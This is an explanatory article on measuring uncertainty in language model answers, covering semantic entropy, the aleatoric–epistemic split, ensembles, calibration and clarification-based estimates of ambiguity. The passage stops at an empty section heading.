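# Epistemic uncertainty in language models beyond the parameters, and its use in deciding when not to answer

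## What kinds of uncertainty does a language model's answer carry?

Uncertainty quantification is the study, within statistics and machine learning, of how far a prediction should be trusted. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false answers as fluently as true ones, so a reader cannot tell them apart by tone. A good estimate of uncertainty would let a system withhold a doubtful answer, look something up first, or ask the user what they meant.

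The right response depends on where the doubt comes from. The training data may have held too little about the subject, the question may be ambiguous, or the outcome may be random, like next week's weather. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) sort the sources of uncertainty by whether they enter through the prompt, the steps of reasoning, the model's parameters or the sampling of the output. Most of the theory was developed for the parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Applying any of it to a language model starts with measuring the spread of the model's possible answers to one prompt.

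### From next tokens to an answer distribution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1 (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*). The program picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A temperature setting controls the random draw. At low temperature, the program nearly always picks the most likely tokens, so repeated runs look alike.

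The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its token probabilities. If the first token has probability 0.8 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.5, their product is 0.4. This product shrinks with every extra token, so a long answer looks improbable merely because it is long. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, though they concede that the correction has little theoretical justification.

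A worse problem is that one answer can have many wordings. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The first two strings mean the same thing, so the model has only two answers, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. These probabilities form the answer distribution, which is the probability a model gives to each possible answer to one prompt, counting wordings with the same meaning as one answer.

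Nobody can list every sentence a model might produce, so the answer distribution is estimated from a sample. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers to each question from a single model. A second language model compares them and groups two answers together if each implies the other. The comparison has to include the question, since "Paris" on its own implies nothing. The probability of a group is the sum of its members' probabilities or, in a simpler version, the share of the ten answers that fall into it. The simpler version performs about as well and also works with models whose token probabilities are not public.

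Both steps introduce error. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, their automatic grouping was right 92.7% of the time on a set of trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied passage. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a grouping failure. When asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes replied "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The program put these in separate groups, which made a stable answer look unstable. Ten draws can also miss possible answers, since one with a true probability of 5% doesn't appear in about 60% of such samples.

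### Entropy

Entropy reduces the answer distribution to one number. An outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a certain outcome carries none and a one-in-eight outcome carries 3. Entropy is the average surprise, with each answer weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, and four give 2. In the French example, the three strings have an entropy of 1.36 bits and the two meanings have 0.47, so most of the uncertainty was about phrasing. Kuhn and colleagues call the entropy over meanings semantic entropy. (They report 0.94 and 0.33 because they use natural logarithms.)

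Entropy is calculated over all the answers a model might give to a question, whereas confidence applies to one particular answer. In the French example the entropy is low, but one run in ten gives the user "London", an answer with a probability of only 0.1. Liu and colleagues note that the literature often uses the two words interchangeably, which is mostly harmless but can mislead in a case like this.

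An answer with low entropy can still be false. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. If six of ten runs named one variant and four named the other, the semantic entropy would be 0.97 bits, near the maximum of 1 bit for two answers. If the model had named the wrong variant all ten times, the semantic entropy would be 0. An error that a model repeats nearly every time is a confident error, and no measure of spread over repeated runs can detect it.

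### Aleatoric, epistemic and parameter uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast the question of whether a fair coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would put both at 50–50. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning that further information would reduce it, while uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it remains whatever one learns.

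Uncertainty is aleatoric, or irreducible, only relative to a stated set of things that one could learn. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes of objects that overlap when the learner has one measurement of each object but no longer overlap when it has two, so the uncertainty is irreducible only for a learner with one measurement. The same dependence appears in arithmetic. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the seventh decimal of √2 as 6 (it is 5), and Shorinwa and colleagues class the uncertainty as epistemic because more training data would remove it. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, class a model's uncertainty about √123456789 as aleatoric because the architecture may be unable to compute it however long the model trains. Someone who also allowed changes of architecture would call both epistemic. Gillis and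 Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly treat the division as a modelling convention rather than a fact about the data.

The classic form of epistemic uncertainty in machine learning is parameter uncertainty, or uncertainty about which weights the model should have. Many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and they can give different answers to questions that the data barely covers. More data rules out some of these sets.

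Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the example of a weather forecaster to distinguish the two levels of uncertainty. If she is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, her doubt is about whether it will rain. She may instead put the chance at 20% with hardly any data, in which case much of her doubt is about whether 20% is the right estimate.

### Splitting the entropy in two

Information theory turns the forecaster's two levels into arithmetic. Suppose several parameter settings are credible, each with its own answer distribution for the same prompt. Averaging these distributions, weighted by how credible each setting is, gives the overall prediction. Its entropy then splits exactly:

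H(Y) = H(Y | Θ) + I(Y; Θ)

Here Y is the answer and Θ the unknown parameter setting. The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the predictions under individual parameter settings. It measures aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty expected to remain once the parameters are known. The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, also called information gain. It measures epistemic uncertainty as the expected fall in the answer's entropy once the parameters are known. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) explains that this term can't be negative because, by Jensen's inequality, a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average.

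Suppose two equally credible settings disagree, with one giving answers A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other giving them 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5 for each answer, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each setting has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the mean of the two entropies is also 0.469 bits. The remaining 0.531 bits are mutual information. The table compares this case with two others that have the same total entropy.

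| Setting 1 (A/B) | Setting 2 (A/B) | Total entropy | Mean entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the coin, every credible model predicts a toss-up. In the third, "kichwa", each model is certain of its answer, but the answers contradict each other. The two rows look the same if you see only the averaged prediction, but the difference matters for what to do next. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) gives the standard argument that more data helps with epistemic uncertainty but not with aleatoric uncertainty.

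Mutual information is symmetric, which we can check by working the first row in reverse. Before the answer is known, the two settings are equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is right. If the true answer is A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first setting to 0.9 and leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, which is again a drop of 0.531 bits. Learning the answer would therefore reduce uncertainty about the parameters by as much as learning the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Active learning, the practice of choosing which examples to label next, relies on the reduction in uncertainty about the parameters.

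All this assumes a probability distribution over parameters, as *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) stresses. An ordinary language model has one fixed set of weights, so the mutual information is zero and all the entropy counts as aleatoric. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) accordingly treats semantic entropy as the aleatoric uncertainty of one model. That label does not fit well with what semantic entropy detects. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model asked about the function of an obscure protein gave a different function on every run. The protein's function is not random, and a model with better training on it would presumably settle on one answer. Farquhar and colleagues attribute such errors to missing knowledge and decline to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

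### Where the other parameter settings come from

A mutual information above zero requires more than one set of weights. Ideally, one would compute the probability distribution over all possible sets, but this is feasible only for the simplest networks. The common substitutes all produce a few sets and treat them as a sample from that distribution.

The deep ensemble is the most direct method. Engineers train the same network several times, often five, from different random starting points and compare the predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg consider it the standard for other methods to meet, largely on evidence from image classification, and they attribute its success to separate runs reaching different solutions. Using five networks multiplies the training, the storage and the computation per answer by five, so a model with seven billion parameters requires storing 35 billion. Kuhn and colleagues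 used a single model partly because training several large ones independently is often prohibitively expensive.

Dropout requires less computation. It switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Leaving it on after training means each run uses a slightly different network, with no extra training needed. But these variants are all close to one solution, and according to Gillis and Trappenberg they tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially on inputs far from the training data. Each variant also needs its own run, which Liu and colleagues consider too much computation for the very largest models.

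A third method builds the ensemble from small additions to one model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Balabanov and Linander used LoRA to fine-tune an ensemble from Mistral-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, and computed the decomposition above on multiple-choice questions. Each possible answer was a single token, so they didn't need to group answers by meaning.

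Storage is no longer the obstacle, but every member still has to run, so five members with ten sampled answers each require fifty generations per question. The adapters also all start from the same pre-trained weights, so their disagreement mostly reflects what the fine-tuning data left open, and a mistake from pre-training can survive in every one of them. Gillis and Trappenberg report a similar worry about large models in general, that members with shared weights may behave like far fewer models than their number suggests. Another option is to compare models that different developers built separately, though this has its own complications.

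### Judging an uncertainty score

Whatever produces the score, there are two separate things to ask of it, and they are easy to mix up.

A confidence score is calibrated if, at every level, it matches the fraction of answers that are correct. For example, 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Calibration applies only to probabilities, so an entropy in bits must be converted to a probability before its calibration can be measured.

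An uncertainty score can also be judged by how well it ranks wrong answers above right ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, using models from 2023, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning.

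A system can rank questions by its confidence in the answers and use the ranking to decide which ones not to answer. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence threshold falls to admit one more question at a time. The table below lists these values for ten invented questions, with the most confident answer first.

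| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage if the system stops here | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.97 | yes | 30% | 0% |
| 0.96 | yes | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | yes | 50% | 0% |
| 0.94 | no | 60% | 17% |
| 0.93 | yes | 70% | 14% |
| 0.92 | no | 80% | 25% |
| 0.91 | no | 90% | 33% |
| 0.90 | no | 100% | 40% |

The ranking is very good. Pairing each of the four wrong answers with each of the six right ones gives 24 pairs, and the wrong answer has the lower confidence in 23 of them, so the AUROC is 0.96. A system that answered only the half of the questions with the highest confidence would make no mistakes. The calibration is very poor, since average confidence is 0.945 and accuracy is 0.6. An operator who trusted these confidences and had the system answer whenever confidence was above 0.9 would expect an error rate below 10% and get 33%.

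Conversely, a score of 0.6 for every question would be perfectly calibrated on these ten but useless for choosing which ones to answer, with an AUROC of 0.5 and an expected risk of 40% at any coverage.

Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. An operator can fit a better scale using a few hundred questions with known answers, and as long as the rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, AUROC and the risk-coverage curve don't change. The new scale holds for questions like those used to fit it, but Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a recalibrated model can still be confidently wrong when the kind of input changes.

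## Why look beyond uncertainty about the parameters?

A deployed chatbot usually runs on one saved set of weights, so the mutual information between its answer and the parameters is zero, whether the training data covered the subject thoroughly or never mentioned it.

If the model that gave a different function for an obscure protein on every run produces ten different functions in ten runs, its answers have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. None of that entropy counts as epistemic uncertainty, although anyone with a protein database could settle the question. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) explains the zero epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian terms. A belief that puts all its weight on one parameter setting cannot represent epistemic uncertainty, so the zero doesn't mean that the model has none.

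Training an ensemble gives an uncertainty estimate above zero, but the estimate may not measure ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem in which a hidden bit decides whether answer A has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, and the available data carries no information about the bit. A learner that kept both possibilities open would have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.531 bits, as in the first row of the earlier table. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. A network gets the best training score by predicting 50–50, so training pushed every network towards that prediction. Disagreement within the ensembles fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.531.

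Young also analyses the opposite case, where many solutions fit the training data perfectly. In such a linear model, doubling the scale of the random starting weights quadruples the variance across the ensemble, even though the data are the same. Both cases are toy problems, and practical ensembles lie between them. Still, the two cases show that networks can agree because of how they were trained rather than because the question is settled.

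### Epistemic uncertainty as what an experiment can reduce

In the position paper *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) propose that something other than the weights might vary when the weights can't. Their framework, called Bayesian Modeling of Experiments, comes from work by the statisticians Dennis Lindley (1956) and Morris DeGroot (1962) on how much one can learn from an experiment. In this framework, an experiment is anything whose outcome one can observe, and epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that the available experiments can reduce.

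Their example is a baker who wants to know which of four flavours her family likes best: vanilla, almond, lemon or coffee. She bakes, and the family rates each cake as delicious, bland or abhorrent. If the flavours start out equally likely to be the favourite, she has 2 bits of uncertainty. If the ratings rule out two flavours and leave the other two equally likely, she has 1 bit left, so the information gain is 1 bit. She can't know the ratings in advance, but she can average the gain over the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. This expected gain is the mutual information between the best flavour and the ratings. A surprising rating can leave her less sure than before, but the expected gain can't be negative.

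Under this framework, whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on the equipment available to the person making the prediction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict its toss better than chance, even though most people treat a coin toss as the standard case of aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a camera and a physics program together predicted the result correctly 90% of the time. The uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so 0.531 bits would be epistemic for someone with this equipment, while the full bit would be aleatoric for everyone else.

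For a language model, the experiment can be a change to the prompt. Let x be the prompt, Y the answer and C some additional text, or context. The information gain from C is

I(Y; C | x) = H[P(Y | x)] − E_C H[P(Y | x, C)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the answer distribution without the context. The second is the entropy with the context, averaged over possible contexts. The context could be a clarification from the user, a retrieved document, a different instruction or a set of worked examples, and adding it doesn't change the weights.

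This gives a different result for the protein. Let C be the protein's entry in a database. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to ten functions before it sees the entry, and then repeats whatever function the entry gives. The entropy falls from 3.32 bits to 0, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic relative to the database, even though the mutual information with the parameters is still zero. But the gain measures only how far the answers narrow, so an entry listing the wrong function would also produce a gain of 3.32 bits.

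Parameter uncertainty is then a special case, in which the experiment is learning the right parameter setting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use this to explain how machine learning came to equate epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty about the parameters. In a textbook problem the dataset is fixed, so only the parameters can vary. In active learning the dataset can grow, and researchers associate epistemic uncertainty with the data. Elsewhere "data uncertainty" means aleatoric uncertainty, so the two groups use similar words for opposite kinds of uncertainty.

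Even in this special case, the mutual information only estimates how far the entropy would fall with unlimited training data. Nobody has unlimited data, so the formula replaces the entropy that would actually remain with the entropy that the learner currently expects to remain. If the learner's beliefs are poor, so is the estimate. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that popular information-theoretic quantities can be poor estimators of what researchers take them to measure, though they are still useful for choosing which data to collect.

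### When the entropy gap is not an information gain

The formula for the gain from a context has a condition attached. The difference between the two entropies is a mutual information only if the answer distribution without the context equals the average of the distributions with it:

P(Y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) P(Y | x, c)

This holds automatically for parameters, because the overall prediction is defined as the average over parameter settings. A language model computes its answers to the bare prompt and the longer prompt in separate runs, and nothing in its construction forces the distribution for the bare prompt to equal the average over contexts. The table below shows what can go wrong, with two equally likely contexts and two possible answers. The last column uses the average over contexts in place of the distribution for the bare prompt.

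| Bare prompt (A/B) | With context 1 | With context 2 | Entropy gap (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | −0.531 | 0 |

In the first row, the condition holds and the two measures agree. In the second, either context makes the model more confident in the same answer, so learning which context is right would give no information about the answer. Yet the entropy gap is as large as in the first row. This could happen if the model becomes more confident whenever the prompt is longer. In the third row, either context makes the model less confident and the gap is negative, which is impossible for a mutual information.

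The remedy is to define the prediction as the average. Vashurin and colleagues generate several possible versions of what the user meant, average the answer distributions and take the entropy of the average. The gap is then a true mutual information, so it can't be negative. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write the same average when they discuss an earlier method based on clarifications, but their general formula uses the model's own distribution for the bare prompt. The drawback of using the average is that the result describes a system that averages over contexts, whereas the user may be talking to a model that answers the bare prompt directly.

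Vashurin and colleagues removed key information from passages and tested how well total entropy distinguished the damaged passages from the intact ones. With an ensemble of four different models, the AUROC was 0.780 for entropy on the passages as given and 0.659 for entropy averaged over clarifications. The AUROCs would have matched if the two distributions had been the same, but there was little reason to expect a match because a separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the clarifications. With an ensemble of fine-tuned versions of one small model, the AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.734 and 0.737, though equal AUROCs only mean that the two entropy measures separate the damaged and intact passages equally well.

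### Gains from several sources do not simply add up

A prompt can be ambiguous, badly worded and short of examples at once. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider an idealised case in which these three sources of uncertainty are independent of one another given the prompt and affect the answer through one intermediate variable. They state that the gain from learning all three equals the sum of the gains from learning each one. If that were right, a developer could measure each source alone and add the results.

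Independence isn't enough for this. For example, a hallway light may have a switch at each end and be on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, the light is on with probability 0.5, so its state has 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning the position of either switch alone leaves that probability at 0.5, so you gain 0 bits. If you learn both positions, you know whether the light is on, so you gain 1 bit.

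In symbols, A and B are independent fair bits and Y = A xor B, which equals 1 when A and B differ. The example fits the idealised case, since A xor B can serve as the intermediate variable. What does hold follows from the chain rule for mutual information:

I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; B | A)

If A and B are independent, A alone gives no information about B. The information B gives about Y once A is known therefore equals the information B gives about A and Y together, which is at least as much as B gives about Y alone. So with independent sources the joint gain is at least the sum of the separate gains, and it equals the sum only if the sources remain independent once the answer is known. The hallway switches don't remain independent, because if you know the light is on, you can work out the position of one switch from the other.

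When sources depend on each other, adding up the information each gives on its own can also overstate the joint gain. Two web pages that copy the same press release might each give 1 bit, for a sum of 2 bits, but reading both still gives only 1 bit.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their setting oversimplified and offer it only as a starting point. They also derive an upper limit on the joint gain, which they suggest as one basis for abstaining, and this limit holds even when the gains don't add up. But when they don't add up, checking sources one at a time can mislead, just as a developer who tested each switch alone would conclude that neither affected the light.

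Young uses the same arithmetic to show that new data can create epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a hidden bit and the answer are independent, so learning the hidden bit would not reduce your uncertainty about the answer. A sensor then reports whether the two are equal. Your total uncertainty about the answer is still 1 bit, but learning the hidden bit would now remove all of it, so the measured epistemic uncertainty has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

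### Is the two-way split worth keeping?

The conventional view treats randomness as a property of the task. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes the randomness of a coin flip as intrinsic to the task and counts only doubt about the coin's bias as epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) allows, like Hüllermeier and Waegeman, that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) agrees that a die roll is random only relative to a model that ignores the microscopic details, but adds that this view has limits in fundamental physics, where some randomness is part of the theory itself. Few questions to a chatbot depend on that kind of randomness.

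Young proves the point about relativity with a noiseless version of the hidden-bit problem. All the training data comes from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips, but the question concerns a second place, where every label equals the hidden bit. Under the standard measure, the whole 1 bit of uncertainty is epistemic, which by the standard definition means that more training data would remove it. Yet a billion more labels from the first place would remove none of it, while one label from the second would remove all of it, so the measure contradicts the definition. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a way of acquiring data, which is very close to what Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say about experiments.

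*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) goes further and argues that the split contradicts itself even in simple problems and doesn't suit agents, which hold conversations and use tools. Its first example is a learner who has narrowed the probability of an event to two candidates, 0 and 1. A researcher who measures epistemic uncertainty by disagreement would call it maximal, because the two candidates contradict each other completely. This is the "kichwa" row of the earlier table, with 1 bit of mutual information. A researcher who counts the models that are still plausible would call it almost minimal, because only two of infinitely many remain. A researcher who measures distance from the training data would want to know how many similar cases the learner had seen.

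Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. If you fit a straight line to curved data, some error remains however much data you collect. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others call it epistemic because a curve could. Many frameworks define epistemic uncertainty as what is left after subtracting the aleatoric part, so this choice changes both estimates.

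Kirchhof and colleagues also cite Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), who compared a wide range of methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between aleatoric and epistemic estimates. In an ensemble of image classifiers, the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. When the estimates are this closely correlated, a system can't use them to determine which kind of uncertainty it faces.

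Kirchhof and colleagues argue that whether a chatbot's uncertainty looks aleatoric or epistemic can depend on when it has to answer. If someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the uncertainty looks aleatoric when the chatbot has to answer immediately, because it can't find out which country is meant, but epistemic when it can ask a follow-up question first. They cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), two engineers who had already concluded that the labels express a modeller's choice about which uncertainties to try to reduce. For conversational systems, Kirchhof and colleagues would instead work on detecting missing information, choosing follow-up questions and explaining in words what remains uncertain.

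Kirchhof and colleagues also give reasons to keep the two terms. The terms are widespread, convey the rough intention behind a method, and remain useful during training, especially for choosing which examples to label. The researchers ask only that anyone using the terms define them and say what the estimate is for. They also defend plain numbers when another program uses the estimate, since a threshold for abstaining is simpler to set on a number than on a sentence.

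Another response is to keep the distinction but make it depend on the information available in a given setting, such as whether someone can clarify an ambiguous prompt. Vashurin and colleagues attribute this view to Sale and colleagues (2026), who they say also argue that different sources of uncertainty may call for different actions. Vashurin and colleagues build on this by separating uncertainty that a clarification would remove from uncertainty that a better model would remove. They call only the second "epistemic", whereas Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would apply the word to both.

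Naming the experiment resolves the puzzle about time. In the Harry Potter case, the uncertainty is epistemic relative to a follow-up question and, at the same moment, aleatoric relative to an immediate answer. Naming the experiment doesn't settle the dispute over the learner with two candidates, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simply adopt mutual information, and a researcher who counts plausible models has no reason to accept that choice. Estimates can also still be correlated, and only empirical tests can establish whether scores for different sources can be told apart on real questions.

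### Objections to the proposal

Bayesian methods need a probability for every possible outcome, which seems to rule out possibilities that nobody thought to list (unknown unknowns). Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reply that a language model gives some probability to every string of text, including answers that no one expected. Statisticians have methods for estimating the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything that hasn't yet appeared in a sample, including such answers.

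This works better for surprising answers than for surprising causes. The model may give the true answer some probability, but that probability can be far too small. The average over contexts also includes only the kinds of context that someone decided to vary. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls doubt about whether the chosen variables and categories are adequate "ontological uncertainty", and treats it as a third kind alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A calculation that uses the wrong variables gives no sign that they are wrong.

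Critics of Bayesian methods also complain that the prior, the probability given to each possibility before the experiment, is often arbitrary. Calculating the information gain requires a prior over the contexts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that for some sources, such as clarifications, one can estimate it by having the language model generate possible clarifications and counting how often each appears. They accept that the problem remains for matters outside the model's knowledge.

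The model's frequencies can also be wrong on familiar matters. Suppose a question has two readings, each with a definite answer, and users mean each one half the time. Learning which one a user means then provides 1 bit of information. If the model generates one reading 99% of the time, the gain estimated from its frequencies will be 0.08 bits, which gives little reason to ask. Looking at the answers alone can't correct this estimate. Vashurin and colleagues observe that a 50–50 split between two answers could come from a clear question about a random event or from an ambiguous question whose readings each have a certain answer. Telling these cases apart requires information, or an assumption, about what people mean.

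A further difficulty, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to name the possible sources of uncertainty before measuring them. Each source requires its own experiments, which can be burdensome because a clarification takes up the user's time and a retrieved document requires a search. They want a way to rule out unimportant sources early, and they point to fractional factorial design, a statistical technique that tests a carefully chosen fraction of the possible combinations of factors. It handles factors with two or three settings, but a prompt has endlessly many. Any such shortcut must also handle cases like the hallway light, where neither factor matters alone. Any uncertainty that remains after the experiments is irreducible only relative to the listed sources, so a source that nobody listed might still reduce it.

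Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that larger models will not remove the need to look beyond uncertainty about the parameters, though they grant that models have been improving in both capability and calibration. Their reasons are that natural language is inherently ambiguous and that some knowledge will always be scarce in text, such as practical skills that people find hard to write down. Kirchhof and colleagues add that the user creates the ambiguity when writing the prompt, so even a model that knew the answer to every question would not know which question the user meant. They cite Min and colleagues (2020), who found ambiguity in 56% of the test questions in a well-known collection of Google queries.

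These replies show that the uncertainty will persist, but not that a system has to calculate it. Kirchhof and colleagues consider whether a model could learn from records of past conversations when to ask questions, as it learns everything else. They think this would mostly work for standardised exchanges such as customer service, where many people have needed to supply the same details. They worry that a model trained this way may ask for something because people usually ask for it at that point, even if the user has already provided it.

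## How is uncertainty about what the user meant measured?

If someone asks "Who is the president of this country?" without saying which country they mean, even a well-informed model could give many different names. This uncertainty would remain after more training, but the user could resolve it by naming the country. The expected information gain from that clarification measures how much of the uncertainty comes from the request itself. Estimating this gain requires guessing what the user might say.

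### Input clarification ensembling

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model do the guessing. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model, the clarifier, writes several clarifications of the prompt, such as a note that "this country" means France.
2. The answering model produces ten answers to the prompt with each clarification added, and a language model groups answers with the same meaning. This gives one answer distribution per clarification.
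3. A program averages these distributions.
4. The program subtracts the mean entropy of the separate distributions from the entropy of the average.

For a prompt x with K clarifications, the result is

I(Y; C | x) = H[(1/K) Σ P(Y | x, c_k)] − (1/K) Σ H[P(Y | x, c_k)]

Suppose the clarifier proposes two countries. For France, the model gives the same name every time, so the entropy is 0. For a small island state, it gives each of two other names half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. Averaging the two distributions gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy of that average, 1.5 bits, is the total uncertainty. The mean of the two entropies is 0.5 bits, which comes from not knowing who is president of the island state. The remaining 1 bit is the gain, which comes from not knowing which country the user means.

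This is the ensemble decomposition with clarifications in place of parameter settings. Varying the input avoids training an ensemble and also works when the weights are private. Hou and colleagues also tried imitating an ensemble by giving one model different sets of worked examples in its prompt. With this method, the part of the entropy that should have reflected ambiguity averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions.

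Their main test used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of Google queries that Min and colleagues labelled as ambiguous or clear. They also had ChatGPT write a set of ambiguous instructions, called AmbigInst. For these, they clarified the instruction and left the accompanying question unchanged. GPT-3.5 answered in both tests. The AUROC here is the chance that an ambiguous input scores higher than a clear one.

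| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, no clarifications | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model how likely the input is to be ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Gain, with clarifications from a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Gain, with clarifications from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 0.671 | not tested |
| Gain, with the dataset's own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |

Semantic entropy barely beats guessing on AmbigQA, because it can be just as high for a clear question that the model can't answer. The gain does better, but how much better depends heavily on the clarifier. With two hundred questions, the margin of error is about 0.07, so the two model-written sets of clarifications may be equally good, but both score far below the human-written set. Hou and colleagues attribute the lower scores on AmbigQA to subtle ambiguities. Min and colleagues report that some of these become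 apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

The scale of the scores also depends on the clarifier. With clarifications from GPT-4, the average gain was 0.28 for clear questions and 0.67 for ambiguous ones. With the Llama clarifier, the averages were 0.55 and 0.91. If an operator had set a threshold of 0.5 for asking the user, switching from GPT-4 to Llama would raise the average score for clear questions above it.

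Hou and colleagues also clarified the inputs a second time and found that the measured ambiguity had dropped sharply. This is reassuring, but they used the same clarifier in both rounds, so it could have missed the same ambiguity both times.

### How small samples imitate ambiguity

Estimating each distribution from ten answers can produce a positive estimate of the gain when the true gain is zero. For the obscure protein described earlier, a model gives a different function on every run. If a clarifier writes five clarifications that don't affect the answers, the ten answers under each one are still all different, so each distribution again has an estimated entropy of 3.32 bits. All fifty answers together are also different, so the average distribution has an estimated entropy of log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. The estimated gain is the difference, 2.32 bits, which is the largest value five clarifications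 can produce, even though the question was unambiguous.

This is an extreme case. If the model chose between two answers at random, the false gain would average only about 0.06 bits. But the error is largest where the model has the least knowledge, and a measure of ambiguity shouldn't react to missing knowledge.

Vashurin and colleagues avoid most of this problem by pooling the answers from all clarifications. Each model then calculates the probability of every pooled answer under every clarification, including answers it didn't produce under that clarification. If the clarifications have no effect, each answer has the same probability under all five, and the false gain largely disappears. The procedure requires access to token probabilities and a lot of computation. With four models, five clarifications and ten answers per combination, there are up to 200 different answers and up to 4,000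 probability calculations per question.

### Answers that are nearly the same

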